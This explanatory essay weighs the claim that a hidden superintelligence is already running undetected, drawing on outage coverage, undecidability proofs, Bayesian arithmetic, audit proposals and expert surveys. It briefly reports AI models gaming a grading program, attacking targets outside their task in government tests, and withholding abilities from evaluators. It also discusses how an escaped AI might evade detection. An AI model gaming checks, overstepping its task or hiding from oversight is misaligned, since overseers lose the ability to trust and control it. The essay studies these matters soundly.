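"SI" stands for "super intelligence", but in the Trump administration's usage that means AI in general. Donald Trump announced the new term at the United Nations in September 2026. He then signed Executive Order 14434, which directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". An ordinary chatbot is therefore SI in a federal document, although it is nowhere near Bostrom's definition. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*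 predicted the confusion, noting that a government report on the risks of "super intelligence" could be about ChatGPT or about a hypothetical system smarter than any human. Mullin follows the rule closely. When a reporter asked him on November 13 whether the ground stop might be related to artificial intelligence, he corrected the reporter's wording, according to NewsBreak's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

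In the contact's theory, a program that writes code and repairs itself fixes one part of an old system, the fix forces changes elsewhere, and the older parts can't keep up. Mullin compared this to a change order on a house, where altering one thing alters everything else. Under this theory, the companies would have installed the programs themselves and would know they were running. The theory is also consistent with CISA's view that the incidents were unrelated, because several organizations could have separate problems with similar tools.

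Some coverage brought this closer to the hidden superintelligence claim. The headline of Lichtenberg's Fortune article described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI", although Mullin had said there was no sign of an attack. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Drops New Chaos Theory After Speaking to ‘One Guy’* said that Mullin suspected "a rogue artificial intelligence platform". Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) presented a second-hand theory as a likely cause. IBTimes UK spelled out "SI" as "superintelligence" in an article about rogue swarms, but also reported that no evidence tied the outages to malicious AI. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that a cabinet secretary had confirmed a superintelligence was loose.

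### What Marcus and others replied

Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and longtime critic of the AI industry, took the theory seriously. He wrote that AI appeared to be "partly responsible" for failing infrastructure, and told Lichtenberg that he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact. He doubted that the companies were being fully candid or that anyone had completely investigated the incidents. Marcus had been stuck in Newark for almost 48 hours, partly because of the ground stop. He suspects unreliable AI tools, which he has warned about for years, and suggested that outside researchers might be able to check this using public logs.

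The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin’s Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories* collected replies from politicians and commentators rather than AI researchers. Representative Ted Lieu, who studied computer science, asked for facts first and listed AI, ordinary software bugs and old equipment as possible causes. Lichtenberg also cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose 1984 book *Normal Accidents* argued that small faults inevitably combine into large failures in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. The Microsoft outage is a good example because each of its contributing conditions was harmless alone.

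The findings published since then give Marcus's suspicion little support. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools as well as a cyberattack. The ground stop began with a technician and a faulty cable. The FAA had launched an AI system called SMART nationwide on November 10, but officials denied that it played any part. The technician's first failed attempt came nearly three weeks before that launch, which supports their denial. Marcus could still be right about the Chase failure, because the public accounts don't establish whether an AI tool wrote any of the faulty software, but that wouldn't require a superintelligence.

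### When a cluster of failures is evidence

Seven major outages in six days could be a coincidence, depending on how often such outages normally happen. If they are independent and average one every six days, the chance of seven or more in a given six-day period is about 1 in 12,000, so a cluster like this should appear about once in two centuries. If they average two every six days, the chance rises to about 1 in 220, and there is a 24 percent chance of at least one such cluster in a year. The count is also unreliable, because reporters already covering a wave of outages pay attention to failures they would usually ignore.

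Outages can also cluster because organizations are changing their systems at the same time. Clayton and Secretary of State Marco Rubio attributed all of the week's failures to patching. Patching fits the NSA case but doesn't fit the others very well, since Microsoft's defect was months old and the FAA's trouble came from a router. System changes in general fit better, because Microsoft, the FAA's contractor, Chase and the NSA had all changed something before the failure, and people were hurrying to replace old equipment and close security holes that autumn.

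Even if the cluster were too unlikely to be chance, it would support the claim only if a hidden superintelligence made such failures more likely. If anything, it should make them less likely. To keep running undetected on other people's machines, an AI would need those machines to work and their owners to have no reason to look closely. The November outages instead led people to intervene and investigate. Microsoft's engineers took servers out of service in groups and restarted them, the FAA disabled a feature on roughly 60 routers, two committees of Congress called hearings, and the transportation secretary asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

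Someone who believes the claim could answer that the AI caused the outages by mistake. That is possible, but an AI clumsy enough to bring down Outlook would probably leave something for engineers to find, and it becomes harder to argue that the same AI has hidden perfectly everywhere else. A believer could also answer that the AI was sabotaging its rivals, as in A. Nobody's essay, but rivals would be in AI companies' training clusters, and these outages hit email, flights and bank payments. The outages would become real evidence if investigators found the same unexplained commands in the logs of several of them and could not trace those commands to any person or known program.

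## Can the claim be tested?

The same unexplained commands in several companies' logs would be evidence for a hidden superintelligence. It is harder to name an observation that would be evidence against one, and some computer scientists have argued mathematically that nobody could ever be sure. Their argument is the claim's best theoretical support.

### What no program can decide

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. Suppose such a procedure existed, called Halt. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary that runs Halt on Contrary's own code, then runs forever if Halt predicts it will stop and stops if Halt predicts it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

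Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extended the result from stopping to doing harm:

1. Take any program T and any input I, and run T in isolation so that it can't hurt anyone.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops. A procedure that could recognize every harmful program could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

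"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" applies the halting problem to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine could run any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. Under these assumptions, no procedure could decide in every case whether the machine will do harm.

The journal version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) warns that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". It bases this on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which answers it gives to which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. For example, no general test can determine whether a program accepts exactly one password. The paper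 treats "display superintelligence" as a property of the same kind. If this is right, a cloud company could never have a scanner that correctly determined, for every program its customers might run, whether it was a superintelligence.

Fox (2024) disputes this conclusion in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on a program's answers. Having ten internal states, for example, is not such a property, and anyone can check for it by counting. Speed can't be determined from the answers alone either. If one program replies in a second and another gives the same replies after a year, Rice's theorem doesn't distinguish between them, but few people would call both intelligent. A superintelligence in particular would have to beat people at activities that require speed, such as chess with a minute on the clock.

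If speed is part of superintelligence, Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a general test for it is possible, and Fox doesn't show that one is. He only conjectures that speed is part of it, because nobody has a definition of intelligence precise enough to prove anything about. His objection also doesn't affect the proof about harm if harm depends only on what a program outputs, although he suspects that containing a machine involves more than its output.

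### What the theorems leave open

Even if Alfonseca and colleagues are right about superintelligence, their result rules out only a procedure that is correct about every possible program. People can still get the right answer about a particular one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this reply in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), noting that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could design a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This second point helps less with a hidden superintelligence, because nobody knows how it would have been designed.

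Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) discussed the busy beaver problem, which asks how much a very simple computer with a given number of internal states can do before it stops. No general method solves it for every size. They wrote that about 40 machines with five states probably ran forever, but that nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the five-state case by listing 181,385,789 machines and deciding whether each one halts, with a proof checked by computer. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. The general problem is still unsolvable, and five-state machines are tiny next to an AI model, but the example now supports the other side, because the impossibility theorem didn't prevent anyone from settling these cases.

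The theorems also assume unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that an exhaustive search could in principle establish whether one fixed, finite system is safe. Such a search could not be finished in practice because there are too many states to check. The eight-chip server described earlier has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, or about 9 × 10^12 bits, which can be in 2^(9 × 10^12) different states, a number with about 2.7 trillion digits. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no algorithm can reliably predict whether a system that rewrites itself will still be safe after the next rewrite. A clean result would therefore apply only to the version tested.

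The problem is more manageable with a time limit. A tester can find out whether a program does something forbidden within an hour by running it in isolation for an hour and watching. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this on every program, because a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, as Contrary does. His simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that most of this difficulty comes from programs built to defeat the checker, not from typical ones. A hidden superintelligence would presumably try to defeat the checker, but to do so by running the checker on itself, it would have to know exactly which check was coming, and testers can change their checks without notice.

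People are also confident about many things they can't prove. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a smartphone app. Nobody can prove that opening one won't eventually cause missile launch codes to be transmitted, but people open apps every day and are right not to worry. The researchers doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, though they grant that approximate checks remain possible, with an error rate that could be very small but never zero.

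The lack of a precise definition of superintelligence may be a bigger practical obstacle than any of these theorems. In his 2005 essay, Dyson distinguished three kinds of problems: those that computers can solve, those that no procedure can solve, and those that have computable answers but that people can't state precisely enough for a computer. Whether a system is a superintelligence is currently a problem of the third kind, because the usual definition relies on phrases such as "practically every field". Testers don't need a perfect definition, though, because few people would argue about the wording if a system solved problems in fifty fields that had defeated the best specialists in each.

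Finally, the halting problem was just as unsolvable in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer. The theorem holds whether or not a superintelligence exists, so it can't be evidence that one does. At most, it explains why a search might miss one.

### The dragon and the teapot

The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. He noted that a bare claim that something exists somewhere is not falsifiable, since no search covers everywhere. Similarly, watching one of Pérez-Acle's programs can prove that it breaks a rule, but can't always prove that it never will. One of them checks even numbers from 4 upward and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have found no such number below 4 × 10^18, but that doesn't prove the program safe.

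A single discovery could confirm the claim, but a failed search can't refute it, because the system might be running somewhere that wasn't searched. The claim becomes testable when someone adds details, such as where the system runs, how large it is and what it does. It can become untestable again if its proponents drop each detail that a search contradicts.

Carl Sagan illustrated this in his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World* with a man who says that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. A visitor sees nothing, and the man says the dragon is invisible. The visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to show its footprints, but the man says it floats. He adds that a heat sensor won't detect its fire because the flames give off no heat, and that paint won't stick to it because it has no body. Sagan asked how such a dragon differs from no dragon.

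The hidden superintelligence claim can go the same way:

| What the claim predicts | What a believer can say if a search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| A busy server that nobody pays for | It pays its bills |
| A customer whose identity doesn't check out | It has hired people to sign for it |
| People who know they work for an odd employer | It has deceived them, or altered the records |
| Records that disagree with independent meters | It controls the meters too |

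Each answer is possible, but it removes one of the claim's predictions. Someone who gives all four answers no longer expects a hidden superintelligence to affect servers, customers, employees or records.

Adding to a claim to save it is reasonable if the addition gives investigators somewhere to look. By the 1840s, astronomers had known for years that Uranus wasn't where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and found nothing, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the oddity without it. Both of Le Verrier's proposals were reasonable because astronomers could check them. The addition that the superintelligence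 pays its bills is reasonable too, since it implies a paying customer whom someone could investigate, but the addition that it controls every meter leaves investigators nowhere to look.

In a 1952 essay, Bertrand Russell wrote that if he claimed a china teapot was orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to see, nobody could disprove it, but nobody would have a duty to believe it either. He argued that the person making such a claim has to supply the evidence. A hidden superintelligence is less far-fetched than the teapot in one respect, because several of the richest companies in the world are trying to build a superintelligence, whereas nobody was trying to put teapots into orbit. That justifies giving the claim a higher probability, but the person who makes it still has to supply the evidence.

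### What finding nothing is worth

An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence against the claim the more likely it was to find a superintelligence if one existed. The probabilities in the rest of this section are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose that, before considering whether anyone has noticed it, a person thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a superintelligence is already running on a commercial cloud, or odds of 1 to 999. New evidence multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For simplicity, assume that a search always finds nothing if no such system exists.

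- A hidden system would leave no trace: 1/999 × (1 ÷ 1) = 1/999, still 1 in 1,000.
- Someone would have noticed a hidden system nine times in ten: 1/999 × (0.1 ÷ 1) = 1/9,990, or about 1 in 10,000.

In the first case, finding nothing is no evidence against the claim, and in the second it cuts the probability by a factor of ten. Neither case fits every version of the claim. A single copy that pays its cloud bills would probably pass an operator's ordinary checks, so a nine-in-ten chance of detection is too high for it, but that figure may be too low for ten thousand copies.

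Someone who doesn't know which case applies can give each a one-half chance. A single unsuccessful search then lowers the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,800. Ten independent searches lower it to about 1 in 2,000, and more searches will barely lower it further, because nearly all the remaining probability belongs to systems that no search would find. Two people can therefore see the same long record of unsuccessful searches and still disagree, because one of them started with more confidence that a superintelligence could hide perfectly and the searches didn't test that belief.

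The same arithmetic means that the possible results of a search can't all support the claim. In the second case above, a search has a 0.09 percent chance of finding the system, which would raise the claim's probability to 100 percent, and a 99.91 percent chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to about 0.01 percent. Weighted by the chance of each result, these probabilities average 0.1 percent, the starting figure. If finding something would raise the probability, finding nothing has to lower it. A person who sees a week of outages as the work of a hidden AI, and a week without outages as proof of its skill at hiding, is breaking this rule.

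An odd discovery can make the claim more probable without proving it. Suppose engineers find a server that has run at full load for a month and can't explain why. If such a discovery is ten times as likely with a hidden superintelligence as without one, it would raise a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. Ten is probably too high, because theft of computing time and bookkeeping errors can also leave servers running for no known reason.

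### Multiplying the premises

Another way to estimate the claim's probability is to put numbers into the earlier formula, which multiplies the probabilities of the three premises, each given that the earlier premises are true.

| Illustrative view | A superintelligence exists on commercial hardware | The operator doesn't notice | It stays hidden from everyone else | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
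| Starting point | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Perfect hiding | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Existence more likely | 1 in 50 | 50% | 20% | 1 in 500 |
| Generous throughout | 1 in 50 | 90% | 90% | About 1 in 60 |
| Skeptical throughout | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10 million |

The generous result is about 160,000 times the skeptical one, so anyone who quotes a single figure should also give the inputs. Most of the difference comes from the first column. Assuming that the system hides perfectly raises the starting result only tenfold, while estimates of the probability that it exists might reasonably differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

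The starting row gives 1 in 10,000, as the earlier calculation did, because the two are nearly identical. Fifty percent of 20 percent is 10 percent, the chance that nobody would have noticed. Multiplying the premises and then lowering the result again because nobody has found anything counts the same evidence twice.

Such estimates most often go wrong because the premises are not independent. Suppose nine in ten possible hidden superintelligences are barely superintelligent and have a 2 percent chance of going completely unnoticed, while the remaining one in ten is vastly more capable and has an 82 percent chance. The average chance is 10 percent, so the answer is still 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the 1 in 1,000 chance of a superintelligence of any kind by the 82 percent for the most capable kind would give about 1 in 1,200. That is eight times too high, because the most capable kind is also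 much less likely to exist.

The error can also make the claim look less likely than it is. A company careless enough to overlook a sudden jump in a model's abilities may also be careless about who uses its machines. If so, multiplying the probabilities of the two oversights as if they were independent would underestimate the chance of both happening.

### A small chance of catastrophe

Someone can accept that the probability is low and still argue that it is too high to ignore. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden superintelligence exists, and a one in two chance that it would then kill all eight billion people, the expected loss is 400,000 lives. Societies do prepare for dangers this unlikely. The Dutch, for example, set the standard for sea defenses in their most populous region based on a storm expected once in 10,000 years.

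This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it shows only that the danger would be serious. The value of a particular check also depends on whether it would help:

Expected lives saved = expected loss × P(the check finds the system) × P(finding it prevents the disaster)

If the disaster would kill 400,000 people, a check with a 1 percent chance of finding the system, and a 10 percent chance of preventing the disaster if it does, would save 400 expected lives. That would easily justify spending a few million dollars. If the system is undetectable, the chance of finding it is zero, so the check would save no lives, however many are at stake. Believers who say that no search could ever find the system therefore give up the best reason to search, which is the lives a search might save.

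Switching off every data center, as a believer might suggest, would certainly do enormous harm, because hospitals, banks and power grids depend on those machines. It might destroy a hidden superintelligence without anyone having to find it, but nobody could tell whether it had worked. If a running superintelligence leaves no trace, the world would look the same whether the shutdown had destroyed it, it had survived somewhere else, or it had never existed, so nobody could ever be sure it was safe to switch the machines back on.

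If a danger can't be detected, people have no reason to prefer one response to its opposite. The hidden system might be hostile, in which case people should attack it. It might strike only if threatened, or it might be protecting people from something worse, in which case they should leave it alone. Critics have long made a similar objection to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite. They point out that another god might punish that belief. Deciding between such possibilities requires evidence about what the system does, and an undetectable system provides none.

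The checks worth paying for are those that would be useful even if no hidden superintelligence exists. One is an audit of computing use, in which a cloud company compares the chips its scheduling software has assigned, the chips its customers pay for and the electricity its servers draw. This can reveal stolen accounts, illicit cryptocurrency mining and forgotten machines, all of which cost money. It could also expose an escaped copy of an AI system that uses chips without paying for them. The audit would miss a copy that pays, so the company would also have to verify who its larger customers are, which helps against ordinary fraud too.

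Shared incident reports let one team or company recognize something that another has already seen. OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody connected them in time. Sharing reports helps with the rogue agents known to exist, and it might also help investigators notice the same unexplained activity in several places.

Outside evaluators could test the versions of the claim that involve a developer. They would need access to unreleased models, because a secret project wouldn't offer its best system to the public. They would also need permission to train the models briefly on correct answers, since testers who could only ask questions did badly at spotting underperformance. Even if they never found a superintelligence, they would learn whether a model could score 15 points higher than its developer believed, which matters for deciding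 how to release it.

These checks would do little to find a mind made of ordinary network traffic, because nobody has described what such a mind would change. For the other versions of the claim, believers and skeptics could learn more from a check if they agreed in advance which results would change their minds. A skeptic might name an unbilled cluster running programs that no company can account for. A believer might agree to consider the claim less likely if auditors matched every large block of chips at the biggest cloud companies to a known customer and purpose. A believer who can't name any such result has no reason to support an audit as a test of the claim, though they may have other good reasons to support one.

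## What researchers and the public believe

People who dismiss the hidden superintelligence claim tend to say that most AI researchers find it implausible. That is probably true, but no known survey has asked researchers whether a superintelligence is already running undetected. Evidence of their views has to come from answers to related questions, such as whether a superintelligence exists at all or when one will arrive.

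### Six researchers who say it exists

The news site Cybernews came closest to asking about this claim directly. From October 1 to 9, 2026, it surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI research papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 5.9 percent said that superintelligence already exists, and 22.3 percent said the same of AGI. Cybernews described superintelligence as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields, which is somewhat easier to satisfy than Bostrom's "practically every field".

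In a sample this small, 5.9 percent is six people. Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, the share among all researchers could easily be anywhere from 3 to 12 percent. The six may also have meant an unreleased laboratory model, or today's public models in Noah Smith's sense, rather than a hidden system.

The answers of the other 94 percent are more useful. Anyone who thinks no superintelligence exists must reject the claim that one is running undetected. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6 percent of the same respondents thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough. Those respondents are unlikely to believe that a company has already made the breakthrough and kept it secret.

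But a multiple-choice answer doesn't show how sure a person is. A researcher can expect superintelligence in six to ten years, as 20.6 percent did, and still think there is a 2 percent chance that one is already hidden somewhere. The survey is therefore evidence that most researchers don't believe a superintelligence exists, but it doesn't measure how implausible they find a hidden one. About a quarter (26.2 percent) accepted part of the story, saying that AI can already improve itself with little human involvement.

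### What arrival dates imply

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has a much larger sample but asks about the future. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the group's latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those invited by mistake. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042.

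AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to judge feasibility, not adoption, so a secret machine could in principle count. But "every task" includes physical work, so a superintelligence without robots would not meet the definition. A researcher could believe that such a system already exists and still give 2042 as the date.

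A forecast that gives even odds by a certain date also allows for earlier arrival. In the group's 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 researchers together gave a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2027. Most of that 10 percent covers machines that the world would have noticed, so the chance of a hidden one is smaller. If the full 10 percent applied by the end of 2026, an assumption that favors the claim, and one arrival in a hundred would escape notice, the chance of a hidden arrival would start at 0.1 percent and the chance of no arrival at 90 percent. Nobody has seen an open arrival, so only those two possibilities remain, and the chance of a hidden one is about 1 in 900. If one arrival in ten would escape notice, it is about 1 in 90. Only the 10 percent comes from the researchers, and the other inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration.

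In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its panel of experts about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median expected year is 2050. Among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, it is 2047.

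These dates show that most of these experts don't expect publicly sold AI to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition of AGI soon. They provide almost no evidence about a hidden system, because the institute counts only "commercially available" systems. A panelist who was certain that a superintelligence was running in secret could still answer 2050.

### Why the dates are weak evidence

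Small changes in wording move the answers by decades. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, respondents gave even odds of it happening by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns about this effect and adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. AI Impacts suspects a gap in the other direction, because frontier companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample. Their staff, who are the people most likely to know about an unreleased system, are therefore probably underrepresented.

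The answers age quickly too:

| Year of survey | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected date moved 19 years closer over eight years. Experts also disagree widely about particular achievements. The same review cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

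If the researchers who answered in December 2024 were asked again now, many would probably give earlier dates. That makes it somewhat more believable that a company could be further along than outsiders think. But the advances these experts predicted too late happened in public, so their error isn't evidence of a secret advance. Even if 2042 is ten years too late, the corrected date of 2032 is still in the future.

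### What the public believes

Polls of the public have more often included the option that smarter-than-human technology is already here. YouGov surveyed 2,177 adult U.S. citizens between February 18 and March 1, 2026, and asked whether any technology would become more intelligent than people. Nineteen percent said this had already happened, 46 percent thought it likely to happen eventually, and 23 percent thought it unlikely. A similar share of people who had ever worked in technology, 20 percent, said it had already happened.

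The YouGov result doesn't show that a fifth of Americans believe in a hidden superintelligence, because the question didn't mention hiding and a person who thinks ChatGPT is smarter than most people could give the same answer. Many who call a machine more intelligent may be thinking of how much it knows. In another YouGov poll that summer, 44 percent said AI was better than humans at answering factual questions, and only 18 percent said it was worse. On complex reasoning, the split was much closer, at 33 to 28 percent. Gallup likewise found in 2026 that Americans increasingly see AI as comparable to people but not better.

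The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes toward animals and AI, asked about AGI, superintelligence and sentience separately in its AIMS survey. According to BroBible, citing New Scientist, the survey covered about 3,500 Americans in three rounds between 2021 and 2023, and 30 percent believed that AGI already existed. Among those who thought superintelligence would come, the median guess in 2023 was five years away, so at least half of them thought nobody had built one yet.

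About a fifth of respondents also believed that some AI was already sentient, meaning capable of experiences such as happiness and suffering. When the institute offered "not sure" as an answer, 39 percent chose it. Sentience is independent of superintelligence, though news stories sometimes treat a belief in sentient AI as a belief in superintelligence. A mouse is probably sentient but can't do algebra, and a machine could exceed every human at science without feeling anything. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute repeated the survey in 2025. The 2023 figures predate most of the models people now use, so they may understate how many Americans now think AGI has arrived.

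Surveys like these measure what people have concluded from chatbots, news and films. Respondents had no special access to data centers, so their answers aren't evidence of whether a superintelligence is running in one.

### Those who warn about it

The researchers most alarmed about superintelligence describe it as something people are about to build. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark says that "we're getting so close to being outsmarted", giving the example of a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together. He thinks people will more likely than not lose control within a few decades if companies race to build such systems without limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, expects "the AIs of the future" to be much smarter than today's. His group thinks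 superintelligence could emerge in one to ten years.

Their choice of tense is informative because both are trying to persuade governments to act. An existing superintelligence would be a far stronger reason to act than a future one, so they would presumably mention one if they had good evidence of it.

In a September 2026 paper, 22 researchers warn that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) lists among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Under some models the researchers cite, progress could become ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation. They propose placing independent inspectors inside AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants. Pachocki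 and Clark have seen unreleased systems, and the paper they signed treats an intelligence explosion as a possibility to prepare for.

### Those who doubt it, and those who can't rule it out

Other researchers think current methods won't lead to superintelligence at all. LeCun has said that large language models will not produce human-level intelligence, according to a September 2026 article in Alliancy. That month, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was even AGI, the newspaper Expansión reported. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans".

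Many academics shared these doubts in early 2025. Barfield reported for the news agency AFP that respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that simply making language models bigger was unlikely to produce AGI. In Fortune (2025), the German researcher Kristian Kersting suggested that companies have a commercial motive for warning that AI is so dangerous that only they can be trusted to run it. If the doubters are right, a secret project would need a new kind of method, not just more chips than its rivals.

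Some of the doubters' evidence is weaker than it was. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement or strategic awareness in any AI. Since then, agents have organized as a group to get around a grading program, and Anthropic has reported that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, under close human supervision. This falls short of the self-sustaining improvement El Louadi meant, but it is now much harder to describe the models as mere tools for completing patterns.

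Few researchers say openly that a hidden superintelligence can't be excluded, and those who do generally don't claim that one exists. Dyson, Alfonseca and colleagues, and Yampolskiy in his 2025 conversation with Rogan all left the possibility open. Yet Yampolskiy wrote in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that superintelligent systems "don't currently exist". He may have changed his mind by 2025, or he may think that one probably doesn't exist but that he couldn't tell if it did.

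A weaker version of the worry appears in an MIT study of 272 experts. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* quotes a participant who imagined 100 or 200 linked agents running across several continents and said that "no one would know what was going on". The scenario involves ordinary agents that nobody can audit, and OpenAI's message board in July 2026 came close to it.

### People who would be in a position to know

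Surveys of academics are weak evidence about a secret project, since academics wouldn't be told about it. Employees who have fallen out with their companies are better witnesses. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, spent three years on the main stage of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where a superintelligence would most likely first appear. He was willing to embarrass both employers in public. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* quotes his accusation that they are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", which suggests they had not yet reached it.

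The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, and DeepMind's Neel Nanda puts it at 10 percent or more. Kokotajlo, another interviewee, speaks of what a superintelligence *would* be able to do. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree. This selection is a serious flaw in a survey of opinion, but it makes the interviewees more likely than their colleagues to reveal a hidden system if they knew of one.

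National security officials might hear of a government project, or of a company that had confided in the White House. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that most respondents, many of them serving in the US government, expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. Officials who knew of such a project could have given the same answers to keep it secret. None of this testimony rules out a project known to only a few dozen people, which is the degree of secrecy the AI Futures Project expects.

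### What developers report about their own models

AI companies publish assessments of how dangerous their models are, often in a document called a system card, and the conclusions can be severe. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, the first of its models to reach that level. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

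Unauthorized behavior worries the developers as well. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar problem in its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The institute tested that model before release, in a simulation and with OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. An analyst cited in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, said that OpenAI considers Astra safer than its earlier models, but that the model may also be less transparent.

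These findings concern particular dangers, and a model can be excellent at hacking without exceeding the best humans in practically every field. Insider.gr also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that Astra might open the era of AGI. That claim is much bolder than any in the ratings but still short of superintelligence. A company that wanted to hide its progress would have had good reason to avoid both the hint and the rating.

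The assessments are weaker evidence about undisclosed models. Developers choose which systems to assess and write most of each report themselves, and their testers can miss an ability that a model withholds. The embedded inspectors that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could reduce the first problem if they can see every large training run, including runs for models the companies do not intend to release.
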